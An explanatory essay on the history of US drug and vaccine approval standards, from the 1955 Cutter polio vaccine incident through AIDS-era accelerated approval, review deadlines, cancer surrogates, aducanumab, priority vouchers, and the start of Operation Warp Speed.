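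Investigators never established exactly what had gone wrong at Cutter. Scheele said they found no sign that it had deliberately cut corners (TIME, *Medicine Cutter Verdict*). *The Cutter Incident*, Treanor's 2006 review of Offit's book, lists an especially virulent strain of virus and a switch to glass filters among the causes, and notes that Cutter released only lots that had passed the recommended tests. A jury found Cutter not negligent but still held it liable because its vaccine had caused the disease it was meant to prevent. Manufacturers remembered the verdict, and liability became an obstacle again in the 1976 swine flu campaign.

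The rules deserve more of the blame than Cutter does. After the recall, laboratories tested 16 of Cutter's 17 lots in cell cultures, which took less than six litres of vaccine, and in several hundred monkeys, some of them given cortisone to make them more sensitive. They found live virus in all six lots that had caused an excess of polio, and in two others. Similar testing before release would probably have kept most of the contaminated doses out of the clinics.

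Haste probably did more harm in the months before licensing than in the few hours between the announcement and the licences. In those months, everyone planned for a summer campaign and nobody insisted on keeping the trial's triple testing, even though the vaccine was much harder to make than the laboratory's usual ones. After the announcement, the advisers could have deliberated for a week and still not known about Eddy's monkeys or the discarded lots. The Public Health Service argued that only experience could have revealed the problems. That is partly true of the filters and the flattening curve, but the laboratory had already seen lots fail in 1954.

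A delay in April would also have done little harm. Among the 4.8 million children in the foundation's clinics, a normal year would have brought about 36 polio cases between 20 April and 21 May. Even a vaccine that was 90 per cent effective from the first injection would have prevented only 32 of them, whereas Cutter's vaccine paralysed about 160 people. The companies could have kept making doses during the wait, so most children would still have had their injections before the worst of the summer. The suspension was more disruptive, and by late summer only 6.5 million children had received the vaccine, according to TIME, instead of the 20 million originally planned.

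The laboratory seems to have applied the official requirements of 12 April as written. They were slightly stricter than the provisional ones of 1954, because they added a potency test, but they were still too weak for the vaccine.

### The new laboratory

The government rebuilt its system of vaccine control within weeks. On 26 May a permanent technical committee, which included Salk and Francis, began advising on which lots to release. The new rules required larger and more uniform samples, cell culture tests at two points in production, and another test on the final containers. They also became binding regulations, whereas the old requirements had been only a guide. On 9 June the Laboratory of Biologics Control became the Division of Biologics Standards, a separate part of NIH with more staff, and it posted a scientist to each of the six factories.

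Between late May and the end of 1955 the government released 37.5 million ml of vaccine under the new rules, and Cornfield and colleagues knew of no further cases linked to it. They did not credit the tests alone, because the companies had improved their production at the same time. The division moved to the FDA in 1972 and, according to FDA's history of the office, eventually became the centre that reviews vaccines today.

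## Did pressure from AIDS activists lower the FDA's standards?

In the 1980s, many of the people pressing the FDA were patients who expected to die before it finished its reviews. AIDS killed almost everyone who developed it, and until 1987 there was no approved drug against HIV, the virus that causes it. Patients and their friends protested outside the FDA's offices, and in the following years the agency approved several AIDS drugs on less evidence than it normally required. But officials in the Reagan and Bush administrations also wanted looser rules, for their own reasons. By 1994, some of the best-informed activists were asking the FDA to slow down.

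### AZT

AZT (zidovudine), made by Burroughs Wellcome, interferes with an enzyme that HIV needs to copy itself. *Fast Track* (Messner, 2008), a history of the FDA's faster routes to approval, describes how the drug reached the market. Human tests began in June 1985. The next trial gave either AZT or a placebo to 282 patients at 12 medical centres. After four months, nine patients on the placebo had died, compared with one on AZT. Reviewers examined the data on 19 September 1986. The trial stopped the next day, and seriously ill patients across the country could soon get the drug.

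Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, later recalled 16 deaths on the placebo instead of nine, but either count is persuasive evidence that AZT reduced deaths. If AZT did nothing and the two groups were the same size, the chance that at most one of ten deaths would fall in the AZT group is about one in 100. With 17 deaths, the chance is about one in 7,000.

The FDA approved AZT in March 1987 after a 107-day review. It relied on a single trial, although it normally asks for two. Its advisers knew that they had no data on long-term use or on patients who were less ill, and that doctors would prescribe the drug to those patients anyway. About 4,000 people were already getting AZT free, and one adviser remarked that the real purpose of their meeting was to decide whether the company would be paid. But the FDA had accepted single trials before when the result was dramatic, and this one had a placebo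 group and measured deaths, so the approval of AZT is weak evidence that the agency lowered its standards.

### Deregulators and protesters

The FDA had long let very ill patients have experimental drugs outside trials, and in 1983 it proposed to turn this informal practice into a rule, known as the treatment IND (for "investigational new drug"). The White House budget office rejected the agency's final draft. It wanted the FDA to grant every request unless the agency could show that the drug was unfit for use, and to let companies charge for unapproved drugs. Frank Young, the FDA commissioner, held out for at least a year. On 9 March 1987 the Task Force on Regulatory Relief, chaired by Vice President George Bush, summoned him to explain himself. Ten days later the FDA published a version with the budget office's changes.

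Martin Hirsch of Harvard Medical School told Congress that releasing unproven drugs would make proper trials impossible, and several members of Congress agreed. The large drug companies also disliked the proposal, and Young later said their trade association "would not live with" it (Grossman 2016, *AIDS Activists, FDA Regulation, and the Amendment of America's Drug Constitution*). The final rule, in May 1987, kept the FDA's power to refuse a drug that might expose patients to an unreasonable extra risk. The agency used that power, and by July 1988 it had granted one of four requests for AIDS-related drugs.

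On 11 October 1988 about 1,000 people from ACT UP (the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power) and allied groups protested outside the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. The police arrested at least 150 of them, and about 550 employees stayed away from work. Eight days later the FDA commissioner, Frank Young, announced new procedures for drugs against life-threatening illnesses. If a drug did well in Phase 2, usually the first controlled tests in patients, the company could apply for approval without running the larger Phase 3 trials.

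The protest can't have produced those rules in eight days. They began as a request from Bush's task force, and the FDA modelled them on its handling of AZT. Bush was also three weeks away from a presidential election. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs* quotes a gay rights group that called the announcement a media event staged for his campaign. Young denied this, saying he had worked on the plan for four years. The group's priority was to widen the 1987 access programme so that patients could get drugs during testing, but the announcement did not include this. Under the new rules, the FDA still expected two independent trials in most cases. Protest may have sped up the announcement, but the 1988 rules, as written, changed the evidence required for approval less than either side claimed.

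### ddI: free first, then approved

By 1989 doctors knew that many patients could not tolerate AZT and that HIV became resistant to it. The next candidate was ddI (didanosine), from Bristol-Myers Squibb. In September 1989 the FDA let doctors give ddI to patients who could not benefit from AZT and could not join a trial, while the trials went on. This arrangement became known as the parallel track. David Kessler, who became FDA commissioner in 1990, said in a speech that 26,000 patients got ddI this way (Kessler (1994), in *IOM 25th Anniversary Lecture*). Mark Harrington, an activist in New York, has given two different figures, 16,000 and more than 35,000.

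The parallel track programme for ddI rested on little evidence. Henry Masur, who chaired the FDA's advisory committee on antiviral drugs, said of some of the eligible patients that "we really do not know whether ddI has a glimmer of efficacy or safety". But the programme didn't change the standard for approval. The company gave the drug free to patients who accepted the risk, and the FDA could still refuse to license it.

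In 1991, Bristol-Myers applied for approval of the HIV drug ddI based on small early trials in 170 adults and 98 children, none with a randomised comparison group. Four of these trials used 24 different doses between them. The FDA found the company's analysis inconclusive, redid it, and was still unsure. It then asked the researchers running a controlled trial for an early look at their patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. Harrington (1996) reports that after eight weeks, patients who had switched from AZT to ddI had gained about 15 CD4 cells per cubic millimetre of blood, while those who stayed on AZT had lost some.

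The agency had a practical reason for looking at cell counts instead of deaths. Its advisory committees had to meet in public, and unfavourable early figures on illness and death might have led patients to quit the trial before it could produce a conclusive result. The committee therefore saw only the laboratory results.

Kessler sat through both days of the July meeting, which was very unusual for a commissioner. He belonged to a working group of the Council on Competitiveness, which Vice President Dan Quayle led and which had succeeded Bush's task force. The group favoured approvals based on laboratory measures. The committee split but voted for ddI, and the FDA approved it in October 1991. In its letter, the FDA told the company to expect immediate withdrawal if the trial's final results did not confirm a benefit. In April 1992 the results confirmed a modest benefit and pointed to a lower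 and safer dose.

The outcome was good, but the FDA had bent its standard to reach it. Ten months before the July meeting, one of the same advisers had called laboratory stand-ins for clinical outcomes "treacherous," and another had said that trials needed to measure how patients fared. No finding since then had shown that patients lived longer when a drug raised their CD4 counts. Kessler later told Congress that the agency had acted as a proponent of ddI, one of the first times it had done so for any drug.

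### How a surrogate endpoint works

A CD4 count is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about, such as how they feel or how long they live. CD4 counts change within weeks, so a trial that measures them can finish sooner than one that counts deaths. Blood pressure is the standard example of a surrogate. Doctors have trial evidence that lowering it prevents strokes, so the FDA approves blood pressure drugs without requiring a new stroke trial for each one.

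A surrogate can mislead even when it tracks the disease closely. Worse pneumonia may bring a higher fever, but a drug that only lowers the fever does not treat the infection. A drug can also improve the surrogate but cause harm in another way. Heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial later compared the drugs with a placebo and found that they increased deaths by 250 per cent, on Kessler's figures. Surrogates can miss real benefits too. Gamma interferon, a treatment for a rare immune disorder in children, had no effect on the laboratory measures researchers had picked, yet after a year it had clearly reduced infections.

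In 1991, doctors could use CD4 counts to identify which patients were in danger, because those with low counts died sooner. Nobody yet knew whether raising the count with the drug ddI would reduce that danger.

The FDA proposed its accelerated approval regulation in April 1992, with ddI as the model, and made it final in December. The regulation covers drugs for serious or life-threatening illnesses that offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatment. It allows approval based on a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, a phrase to which the agency attached no number. In the final rule (Federal Register, 1992), the FDA explained that evidence of just any biological activity would not be enough, but that a surrogate could be less well established than blood pressure. Evidence for a surrogate could come from epidemiological studies, the effects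 of other treatments or the biology of the disease, and the FDA would judge each surrogate separately.

Kessler laid out the thresholds for each route as follows.

| Route | Evidence needed | Can the company charge? |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel track | The drug is "promising" | No |
| Treatment IND | It "may be effective" | Yes, but insurers rarely pay |
| Accelerated approval | Effect on a surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict benefit | Yes |
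| Ordinary approval | "Substantial evidence" of benefit | Yes |

In return for early approval, companies had to verify the benefit in adequate and well-controlled trials, which the FDA expected to be under way by the time it approved the drug. They also had to submit their advertising to the agency in advance. If the trials failed or the company delayed them, the FDA could withdraw the drug through a shorter procedure. The agency wanted that procedure because manufacturers had fought in court for years after the 1962 law to keep unproven drugs on sale.

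### Was it a lower standard?

Paul Leber, an FDA official, wrote that the rule seemed inconsistent with the legal requirement for substantial evidence, and suggested that a change of this size might be better left to Congress. The FDA replied that it was using a different type of data to meet the same standard. Kessler told his advisers more bluntly in April 1992 that the rule made it policy "to accept less data", although he too denied that the standard had changed. Both of his statements can be true only if "standard" means the wording of the statute, which stayed the same while the amount of evidence needed to satisfy it fell.

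The FDA did refuse some requests. It turned down a biotechnology trade group that asked it to approve drugs on clinical outcomes with a looser statistical test, a p-value of 0.15 or 0.20 instead of the usual 0.05. The change would have raised the chance of passing a useless drug in one trial from 2.5 per cent to 7.5 or 10 per cent (see the earlier discussion of thresholds). Yet Lo and his colleagues later recommended something close to this for fatal diseases. A looser test has a clear advantage over a surrogate such as the CD4 count, because it adds a known amount of risk, while nobody knew how much risk came with relying on CD4 counts.

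Companies were divided, with the large ones arguing that no new rule was needed. Medicine in the Public Interest, whose president, Louis Lasagna, had led the federal committee that recommended accelerated approval, opposed making trials after approval a legal condition. Without that condition, companies could have sold drugs approved on surrogate endpoints with no legal duty to confirm that the drugs helped patients.

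### ddC

The advisory committee reviewed Hoffmann-La Roche's ddC (zalcitabine) in April 1992, five days after the FDA proposed the rule. Roche wanted approval for ddC alone and for ddC combined with AZT.

The evidence for using ddC alone was bad. In a trial of 635 patients, those on ddC were almost twice as likely to die as those on AZT, and a safety board stopped the trial early. Another trial, in patients who had already taken AZT for a year, enrolled 111 volunteers instead of the planned 320. Roche said the free ddI programme had drawn the others away. Severe nerve pain was also a common side effect of ddC. The committee rejected ddC for use alone by eight votes to two.

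Roche's main evidence for combining ddC with AZT was a trial that divided 56 patients among six treatments, about nine per group. The FDA again sought more evidence and obtained early results from a Burroughs Wellcome study, in which the combination raised CD4 counts about twice as much as AZT alone. The committee voted nine to three in favour, and the FDA approved the combination in June, six months before the regulation was final.

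Some pressure came from an illegal market. ddC was easy to make, and patients had been buying it from amateur chemists. In *Before the Discovery of HAART*, Harrington reports that FDA tests found some of these pills empty and others with ten times the recommended dose. That is a decent argument for a legal supply but not evidence that the drug works. Harrington sat on the panel and admits he voted yes "not because it looked effective" but because patients were desperate for new treatments.

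In 1993 a larger trial, ACTG 155, found the combination no better than either drug alone in patients who had already taken AZT. Harrington, a harsh critic of Roche, says the company never did the follow-up studies it had promised. But his complaint fits Kessler's 1994 admission that the FDA needed to do better at making sure such studies were on their way when it approved a drug.

### Did CD4 counts predict benefit?

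The Concorde trial, a British and French study, tested whether people with HIV should start AZT before they had symptoms. In spring 1993 its investigators reported that starting early brought no long-term benefit. AZT was known to raise CD4 counts, so the early starters should have done better if a rise reliably led to better health. CD4 counts still show how far the disease has progressed, but the result undercut the idea that a small rise over a few weeks predicts health years later. The likely reason is that HIV grew resistant to AZT when the drug was used on its own.

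Cox (1995), an activist's critique of the FDA's evidence standards, cites a review by the statistician Tom Fleming, who found that CD4 changes and clinical results pointed the same way in only about 51 per cent of cases. Taken at face value, this means that an official who gave a drug an even chance of helping should have raised that to only about 51 per cent after seeing a favourable CD4 result. The figure probably understates how well CD4 changes predicted clinical benefit. Many of the drugs had small effects and many of the trials were small, so the clinical results would often have pointed the wrong way by luck, which alone would move the rate of agreement towards 50 per cent.

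In 1994 the head of the FDA's antiviral division told advisers that he now preferred companies to design trials around patients' health, and Kessler called CD4 counts a weaker predictor than he would like. Even so, that June the agency approved d4T (stavudine), another drug of the same type, on the basis of CD4 counts.

Researchers soon had a better surrogate, the amount of virus in the blood. In January 1995 David Ho and colleagues used a new test that measured it directly. Ritonavir, one of a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors, cut the amount of virus by 99 per cent within two weeks, while ddC, by Harrington's account the weakest of the older drugs, cut it by about two-thirds.

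### Why some activists asked the FDA to wait

The Treatment Action Group (TAG), a small New York organisation that grew out of ACT UP, helped win the new rules, but by 1994 its members thought companies were abusing those rules. Harrington, one of its leaders, argued that activists who had good doctors and were eager to try experimental drugs did not represent most people with HIV, who needed to know whether an expensive and toxic pill was worth taking.

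The dispute was sharpest over Roche's saquinavir, the first protease inhibitor put forward for approval. Roche had tested it in a trial of 302 patients, with modest effects on CD4 counts and virus levels, and was preparing to ask for accelerated approval. On 16 June 1994 TAG and three other groups wrote to ask Kessler not to invite the application yet. They feared that approving saquinavir on so little evidence would set the standard for every later protease inhibitor. They also wanted thousands more patients to receive the drug first through a parallel track, as had happened with ddI, so that rare side effects would show up.

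Harrington explains in his later account that TAG also worried about drug resistance. Roche's dose of saquinavir was much too low, but it was high enough to breed resistant virus, and the resistance extended to the other early protease inhibitors. A patient who took it in 1994 could therefore lose the benefit of a strong drug in 1996. This hardly mattered to someone about to die, but waiting might be safer for the much larger number who could expect to live a few more years.

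Other activists were furious. *Barron's* published an article headlined "Do We Have Too Many Drugs for AIDS?", and TAG became, in Harrington's words, the most unpopular AIDS organisation in the country. Almost fifty people spoke at a two-day FDA hearing in September, and most wanted to keep early approval as it was. TAG replied that it wanted to save accelerated approval by making companies meet their obligations under it.

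The Treatment Action Group (TAG) got much of what it asked for. Roche doubled one of its main trials from 1,500 patients to 3,000. Abbott, which made ritonavir, adopted a trial design that TAG's Spencer Cox had proposed, in which patients took whatever older drugs they chose and were randomly assigned to add either ritonavir or a placebo. In February 1996 Abbott reported that ritonavir had halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS, and the FDA gave it full approval almost immediately. Roche's saquinavir had won accelerated approval in late 1995, and by May 1996 Roche could show that it also prolonged survival when combined with an older drug.

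### Three readings

Cox argues that the standard fell. AZT had a placebo-controlled trial that counted deaths, ddI had borrowed CD4 data, and ddC had nine patients in each group. He thought that the FDA had created a "mandate for ignorance", since once small trials were enough for approval, a company could only lose by running large ones. He is right that the standard fell from 1991 to 1994, but part of the decline came from the drugs, because a rigorous trial quickly detects a strong effect like ritonavir's but not a weak one. The FDA also turned down ddC as a standalone treatment. And activists were not the only cause. Messner shows that the agency had been accepting tumour shrinkage as evidence for cancer drugs well before AIDS, and deregulators had been pushing for looser rules since the early 1980s. In The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*, a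 veteran of the movement regrets how useful its early slogan, "the FDA is killing us", was to the deregulators.

Kessler leaned toward the view that the FDA had corrected its standard, because the old rules had been too strict for dying patients with no other treatment. The experience with ddI supports him. But ddI's early approval gained less than it seems, since the confirming results arrived six months later and many thousands of people were already taking the drug free. The best argument for early approval is that it made drugs available to people who had trouble getting them before. Of the patients who got d4T before approval, 85 per cent were white, and activists from the rural South told Kessler that the nearest doctor willing to prescribe an experimental drug could be a day's journey away. Any pharmacy could supply an approved drug, at least to those who could pay.

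On the last reading, **patients got access to drugs, but less was learned about how to use them**. The case of ddC fits this reading best, because its trial lost volunteers to free ddI and its maker had little reason to finish the follow-up work once it was selling the drug. Years later, doctors still did not know when, or whether, to switch a patient from AZT to ddI.

Harrington thinks that most of this loss was avoidable, and a calculation supports him. Suppose patients on an old drug die at a rate of 25 per cent a year and a new drug cuts that by a fifth. A trial needs about 630 deaths to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That takes about four years with 1,000 patients, but only about two months after enrolment with 16,000, his lower figure for the ddI programme. Some of those patients would have refused to have their treatment chosen at random, and Kessler warned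 that many would. But Bristol-Myers later assigned 27,000 patients on its free d4T programme to one of two doses and learned that the lower one was safer. The FDA could have asked for a similar comparison with ddI in 1989, when it had the most leverage because the company was not yet allowed to sell the drug.

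## Do permanent fast routes and review deadlines make decisions worse?

AIDS deaths in the United States fell quickly once patients could combine ritonavir and similar drugs with older ones, but two changes made in 1992 outlasted the emergency. Accelerated approval became a routine way to license cancer drugs. A separate law gave the FDA fees from drug companies in exchange for deadlines on its reviews. Both put the agency under constant pressure to hurry, even when no politician is paying attention.

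### Fees in return for deadlines

Before the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, the FDA had no effective time limit on its reviews of new drugs. Under the act, companies help pay for the agency's staff, and the agency promises to review 90% of applications on time. It has six months for priority drugs, which may offer something that existing treatments lack. The limit for other drugs was 12 months until 1997, when it became 10 months. If the agency kept missing its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees and the reviewers they paid for.

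Reviewers can meet a deadline by turning a drug down, so the law did not change the criterion for approval, but it could change how carefully they apply it. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, looked for such an effect in 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimated the chance, in each month of a review, that the agency would approve a drug still awaiting a decision. For priority drugs after 1992, that chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as high as in the eighth. Before 1992, approvals in the sixth month had been unusually rare. When Congress shortened the limit for ordinary drugs, the chance of approval peaked in the tenth month instead of the twelfth.

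The slump after the deadline is also a problem. Once a drug misses the deadline, it no longer counts towards the agency's target, so its reviewers have less reason to hurry and some patients may wait longer for it.

### Do drugs approved near a deadline cause more harm?

In a 2008 *New England Journal of Medicine* article, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn first raised the possibility that review deadlines make decisions worse. They found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA said it could not reproduce their figures, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. An FDA official added that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the drugs approved at other times are a small and probably unusual group.

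Carpenter admitted some mistakes but said that the FDA's records also contained errors and that his conclusion stood (KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*). In the corrected data, 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems. That is about 13 drugs, so the true rate could plausibly be between 8 and 24 per cent, and reclassifying a few drugs could change the result.

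The 2012 study covered 337 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later boxed warning (the most serious kind on a US drug label) were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high, but this estimate rests on few cases because withdrawals are rare. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the problem arises at the end of a review, when staff settle the wording of the label and the plans for managing risks. A hurried reviewer might correctly approve a drug but leave a needed warning off its label.

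Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, removed what they considered clear errors from the data and added variables that the 2012 study had left out. The link between deadlines and safety problems was then neither robust nor statistically significant. All three worked for the FDA, which had a stake in the answer, but their objection about missing variables is serious.

Drugs approved just before a review deadline can be more likely to need a severe warning later even if the deadline has no effect on decisions, because difficult drugs take longer to review. Suppose an agency approves 100 simple drugs and 100 difficult ones, and 5 per cent of the simple drugs and 20 per cent of the difficult ones later need a severe warning, however long the review takes. If 80 of the difficult drugs and 30 of the simple ones reach the last two months before the deadline, about 16 per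 cent of the drugs approved in those months will need a warning, against 8 per cent of the rest.

To deal with this, Carpenter and colleagues also compared the near-deadline drugs with drugs that had spent a similar time under review before 1992, when there was no deadline. The pattern persisted. This is better evidence than the simple comparison, but medicine and the FDA changed in other ways after 1992. The deadlines probably made some reviews a little worse, but the size of the effect is unknown.

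Even if the effect is real, the deadlines could still have done more good than harm. The best evidence for this comes from Philipson and colleagues, who found that faster reviews saved more years of life than they took. But their estimate of harm included only drugs that were later withdrawn, so it left out harm from missing warnings on drugs that stayed on sale.

### The December surge

Regulators also hurry when no law requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examines drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, going back to 1980. December accounted for 15 per cent of approvals in the United States and 21 per cent elsewhere, compared with the 8 per cent or so expected if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also bunched in the last ten days of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving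 in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries.

The three economists think that regulators are rushing to finish pending work. They suggest that regulators in a rush approve drugs rather than refuse them because people judge agencies by the number of drugs they approve, and companies complain immediately about refusals.

Drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reports of adverse effects than others for the same disease. The excess was larger after Decembers with an unusually large share of the year's approvals, as a rush would produce. Taken separately, the US estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the European one is well past it. Popular drugs attract more reports, but adjusting for market size made little difference.

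Cohen and colleagues use these figures to estimate the number of deaths. US and European regulators approve about 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug attracts about 1,200 reports. A 20 per cent excess comes to about 18,500 extra reports, and if 7.6 per cent of them involve a death, about 1,400 people die each year. Other assumptions give up to 9,000. These estimates deserve little weight, because a report records only a suspicion that the drug caused harm, and many of the patients who died were already very ill. The economists also say they can't measure the benefits of earlier approval, so they don't know whether the rush does more harm than good.

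They also checked whether companies were timing risky applications for December decisions. US drugs due for a decision that month had no more adverse reports than the others, which suggests companies were not doing this. But the result also weakens the case that a December rush made drugs more dangerous, because drugs due then should have shown at least part of the excess. Perhaps too few of them received their decision on time for the effect to appear.

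A simple remedy would be for agencies to review their late-December drug approvals again in January, before the drugs go on sale. Cohen and colleagues suggest this, along with a cap on approvals in any one month.

### Accelerated approval moves to cancer

Cancer drugs made up more than 80 per cent of accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020. The usual surrogate endpoint is the share of patients whose tumours shrink. In many of the trials, every patient gets the drug and there is no comparison group. A company can run such a trial quickly with few patients, but tumours that shrink can grow back, and the patient may not live any longer.

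AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) describes a study by Edward Cliff, Ian Liu and Aaron Kesselheim at Harvard of accelerated cancer approvals from 2013 to 2023, counting each use of a drug as a separate approval. For 46 of these approvals, companies had had at least five years to finish a confirmatory trial. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, 10 had been withdrawn, and trials for the other 7 were still running. Only 20 of the 46 had shown a clinical benefit, so at least 9 were converted without showing one. Some conversions relied on tumour shrinkage, the same kind of evidence used for the early approval. Cliff pointed out that the FDA loses much of its leverage when it converts a drug, because the drug becomes harder to withdraw.

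Other counts are similar. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covered 102 confirmatory trials, of which 34 showed that patients lived longer. Longer survival is hard to show in slow-growing cancers, because patients often go on to other treatments that make the drug's effect harder to measure. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, which runs to August 2025, found that 18 of the 67 single-arm approvals still awaiting confirmation were past the deadline for their trials. By then the FDA had withdrawn 23 approvals based on single-arm trials, after an average of five years. In half of the trials behind the withdrawn approvals, the drug had shrunk tumours in less than about a quarter of patients. A weak early result therefore looks like a warning sign, though one withdrawn drug had shrunk tumours in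 66 per cent of patients.

Getting successful drugs to patients early means also approving some that fail, but some of the successes were large. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated that early access gave patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for people over 65, about 76,000 more years of life in total. Between 2012 and 2020, about 179,000 of these patients received a drug after its accelerated approval but before the final decision, so the average gain was roughly five months.

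The gain was very uneven across drugs. Three approvals accounted for 68 per cent of it: nivolumab for melanoma, and pembrolizumab and pemetrexed for lung cancer. More than half of the patients took drugs that had not been shown to prolong life. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, about $263,000 for each year of life gained, but the figure was $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer. The estimate slightly favours the defenders, because Naci and colleagues assigned prescriptions that could have been for several uses to one that prolonged life. It also ignores side effects. Still, if the FDA had refused all these drugs until the final trial, older patients would have lost tens of thousands of years of life. The case against the agency is that it left failed drugs on sale for years and let companies finish their trials late, which has little to do with how early it approved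 them.

### Aducanumab

Biogen's aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped its two large trials of the drug in 2019 because they seemed certain to fail. Later data from one trial suggested that a high dose slightly slowed patients' decline, but the other still showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA's advisory committee voted almost unanimously against the drug, and several members criticised the agency for being too friendly with the company (Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong*).

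In June 2021 the FDA granted aducanumab accelerated approval despite the committee's unfavourable vote. The committee had judged whether the drug slowed patients' decline, but the agency approved it because it removed amyloid. Changing the criterion after the vote looks like bending the standard, though the FDA did give scientific reasons. Its reviewers disputed the panel's conclusions and cited data from two other antibodies then in trials, donanemab and BAN2401 (now called lecanemab). Both drugs later slowed decline modestly, so amyloid was a better surrogate than many critics thought. But nobody had that result in 2021, and it doesn't explain why one of aducanumab's own trials failed. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024, before its confirmatory trial had finished.

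In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require, rather than just expect, that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug. Congress also made it easier to remove drugs whose makers don't meet their commitments, according to Medical Xpress (2024). Withdrawals were already getting faster. Cliff and his colleagues found that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 across approvals from 2013 to 2017. The trials overdue in 2025 suggest that the law has not ended the delays, although some of those approvals are older than the law.

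### Reviews in one or two months

In June 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, launched the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme. It promised a decision in one or two months on drugs that served national priorities, including affordable prices and manufacturing in the United States. A company could apply with a 350-word statement. By June 2026 the agency had issued 22 vouchers and approved seven drugs (BioSpace's *FDA’s new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many ‘uncomfortable’*).

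One of the first approvals under the FDA's new priority voucher program was for a combination of two Johnson & Johnson drugs for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The combination had cut the risk of death by 54 per cent in a Phase 3 trial, and with evidence that strong, a faster review probably saved lives. Another early approval went to a version of an antibiotic that the FDA had first approved in 2002, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* (2026). It is hard to see why that drug needed a faster review.

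Outside experts told the Associated Press that the FDA's normal reviews, which take six to ten months, are already the fastest in the world (*Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program*). Kesselheim said the agency could not do the same detailed review in one or two months. Staff working on an anti-obesity pill learned that they could skip some regulatory steps to meet the timetable. Reviewers could still slow things down, as the agency delayed two other reviews, partly over safety concerns that included a patient's death. A health department spokesman said the programme put "gold standard scientific review" first. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (RAPS's *DIA*).

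How the agency chose the drugs may matter more than the timetable. The 1992 deadlines apply to every company, but Makary's office picked the voucher winners by criteria that even interested companies found unclear. When Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk agreed to cut the prices of their obesity drugs, FDA staff rushed to vet vouchers for both in time for President Trump's news conference, people involved told the Associated Press. The White House could now offer faster review in a negotiation. It was unclear which officials could legally sign approvals under the programme. Richard Pazdur, who led the FDA's cancer work for many years, said that the firewall between political appointees and reviews had been breached (Sutter, 2026, *Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Program Reflects US FDA Review Politicization, Pazdur Says*).

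Political involvement did not always help the company. Sanofi reportedly asked to give up its voucher for a diabetes drug after Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting head of the drug centre, interfered. Her successor confirmed the interference in a memo. Barrie (2026) reports in *FDA puts commissioner's priority voucher framework on ice* that the FDA put the programme on hold in November 2026, after Makary had left.

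Seven approvals are too few to show whether the short reviews missed anything. If voucher drugs had severe safety problems at the 15 per cent rate in Carpenter's corrected figures, we would expect about one of the seven to have such a problem eventually, but there would still be about a one in three chance that none did.

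## How did Operation Warp Speed save time?

A faster FDA review can bring a new product forward by a few months at most, because most of the delay comes earlier, while companies design and test the product and prepare factories. In 2020 the US government shortened those earlier stages for COVID-19 vaccines. On 15 May it announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Defense that aimed to produce 300 million doses. By the end of the year it had committed about $13 billion, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

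According to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*, a new vaccine has traditionally taken more than ten years from the first laboratory work to approval. Moderna's took 340 days from design to emergency authorisation. The first two dates in Moderna's column come from *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*.

| Step | Ordinary vaccine | Moderna's vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Years of laboratory and animal work | 13 January 2020, two days after China shared the virus's genome |
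| First injection | After animal safety tests | 16 March |
| Large trial starts | Usually after the smaller trials and months of review | Late July |
| Results | With at least six months of safety follow-up | November, with a median of about two months |
| FDA decision | Licence | Emergency authorisation, 18 December |
| Mass production | Mostly once the company knows the vaccine works | During the trials |

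### Work done before 2020

Researchers had done some of the slow work before the pandemic. Moderna's vaccine consists of mRNA, a molecule that carries genetic instructions, inside tiny particles of fat. Human cells follow the instructions to make the spike protein that the virus uses to enter cells, and the immune system learns to recognise it. Developers call this kind of technology a platform because a company can aim it at a new virus by changing the instructions and keeping most of the rest. The Pentagon's research agency awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million in 2013 to develop its platform. No licensed vaccine had yet used mRNA, though, so experience with it came from trials rather than mass vaccination.

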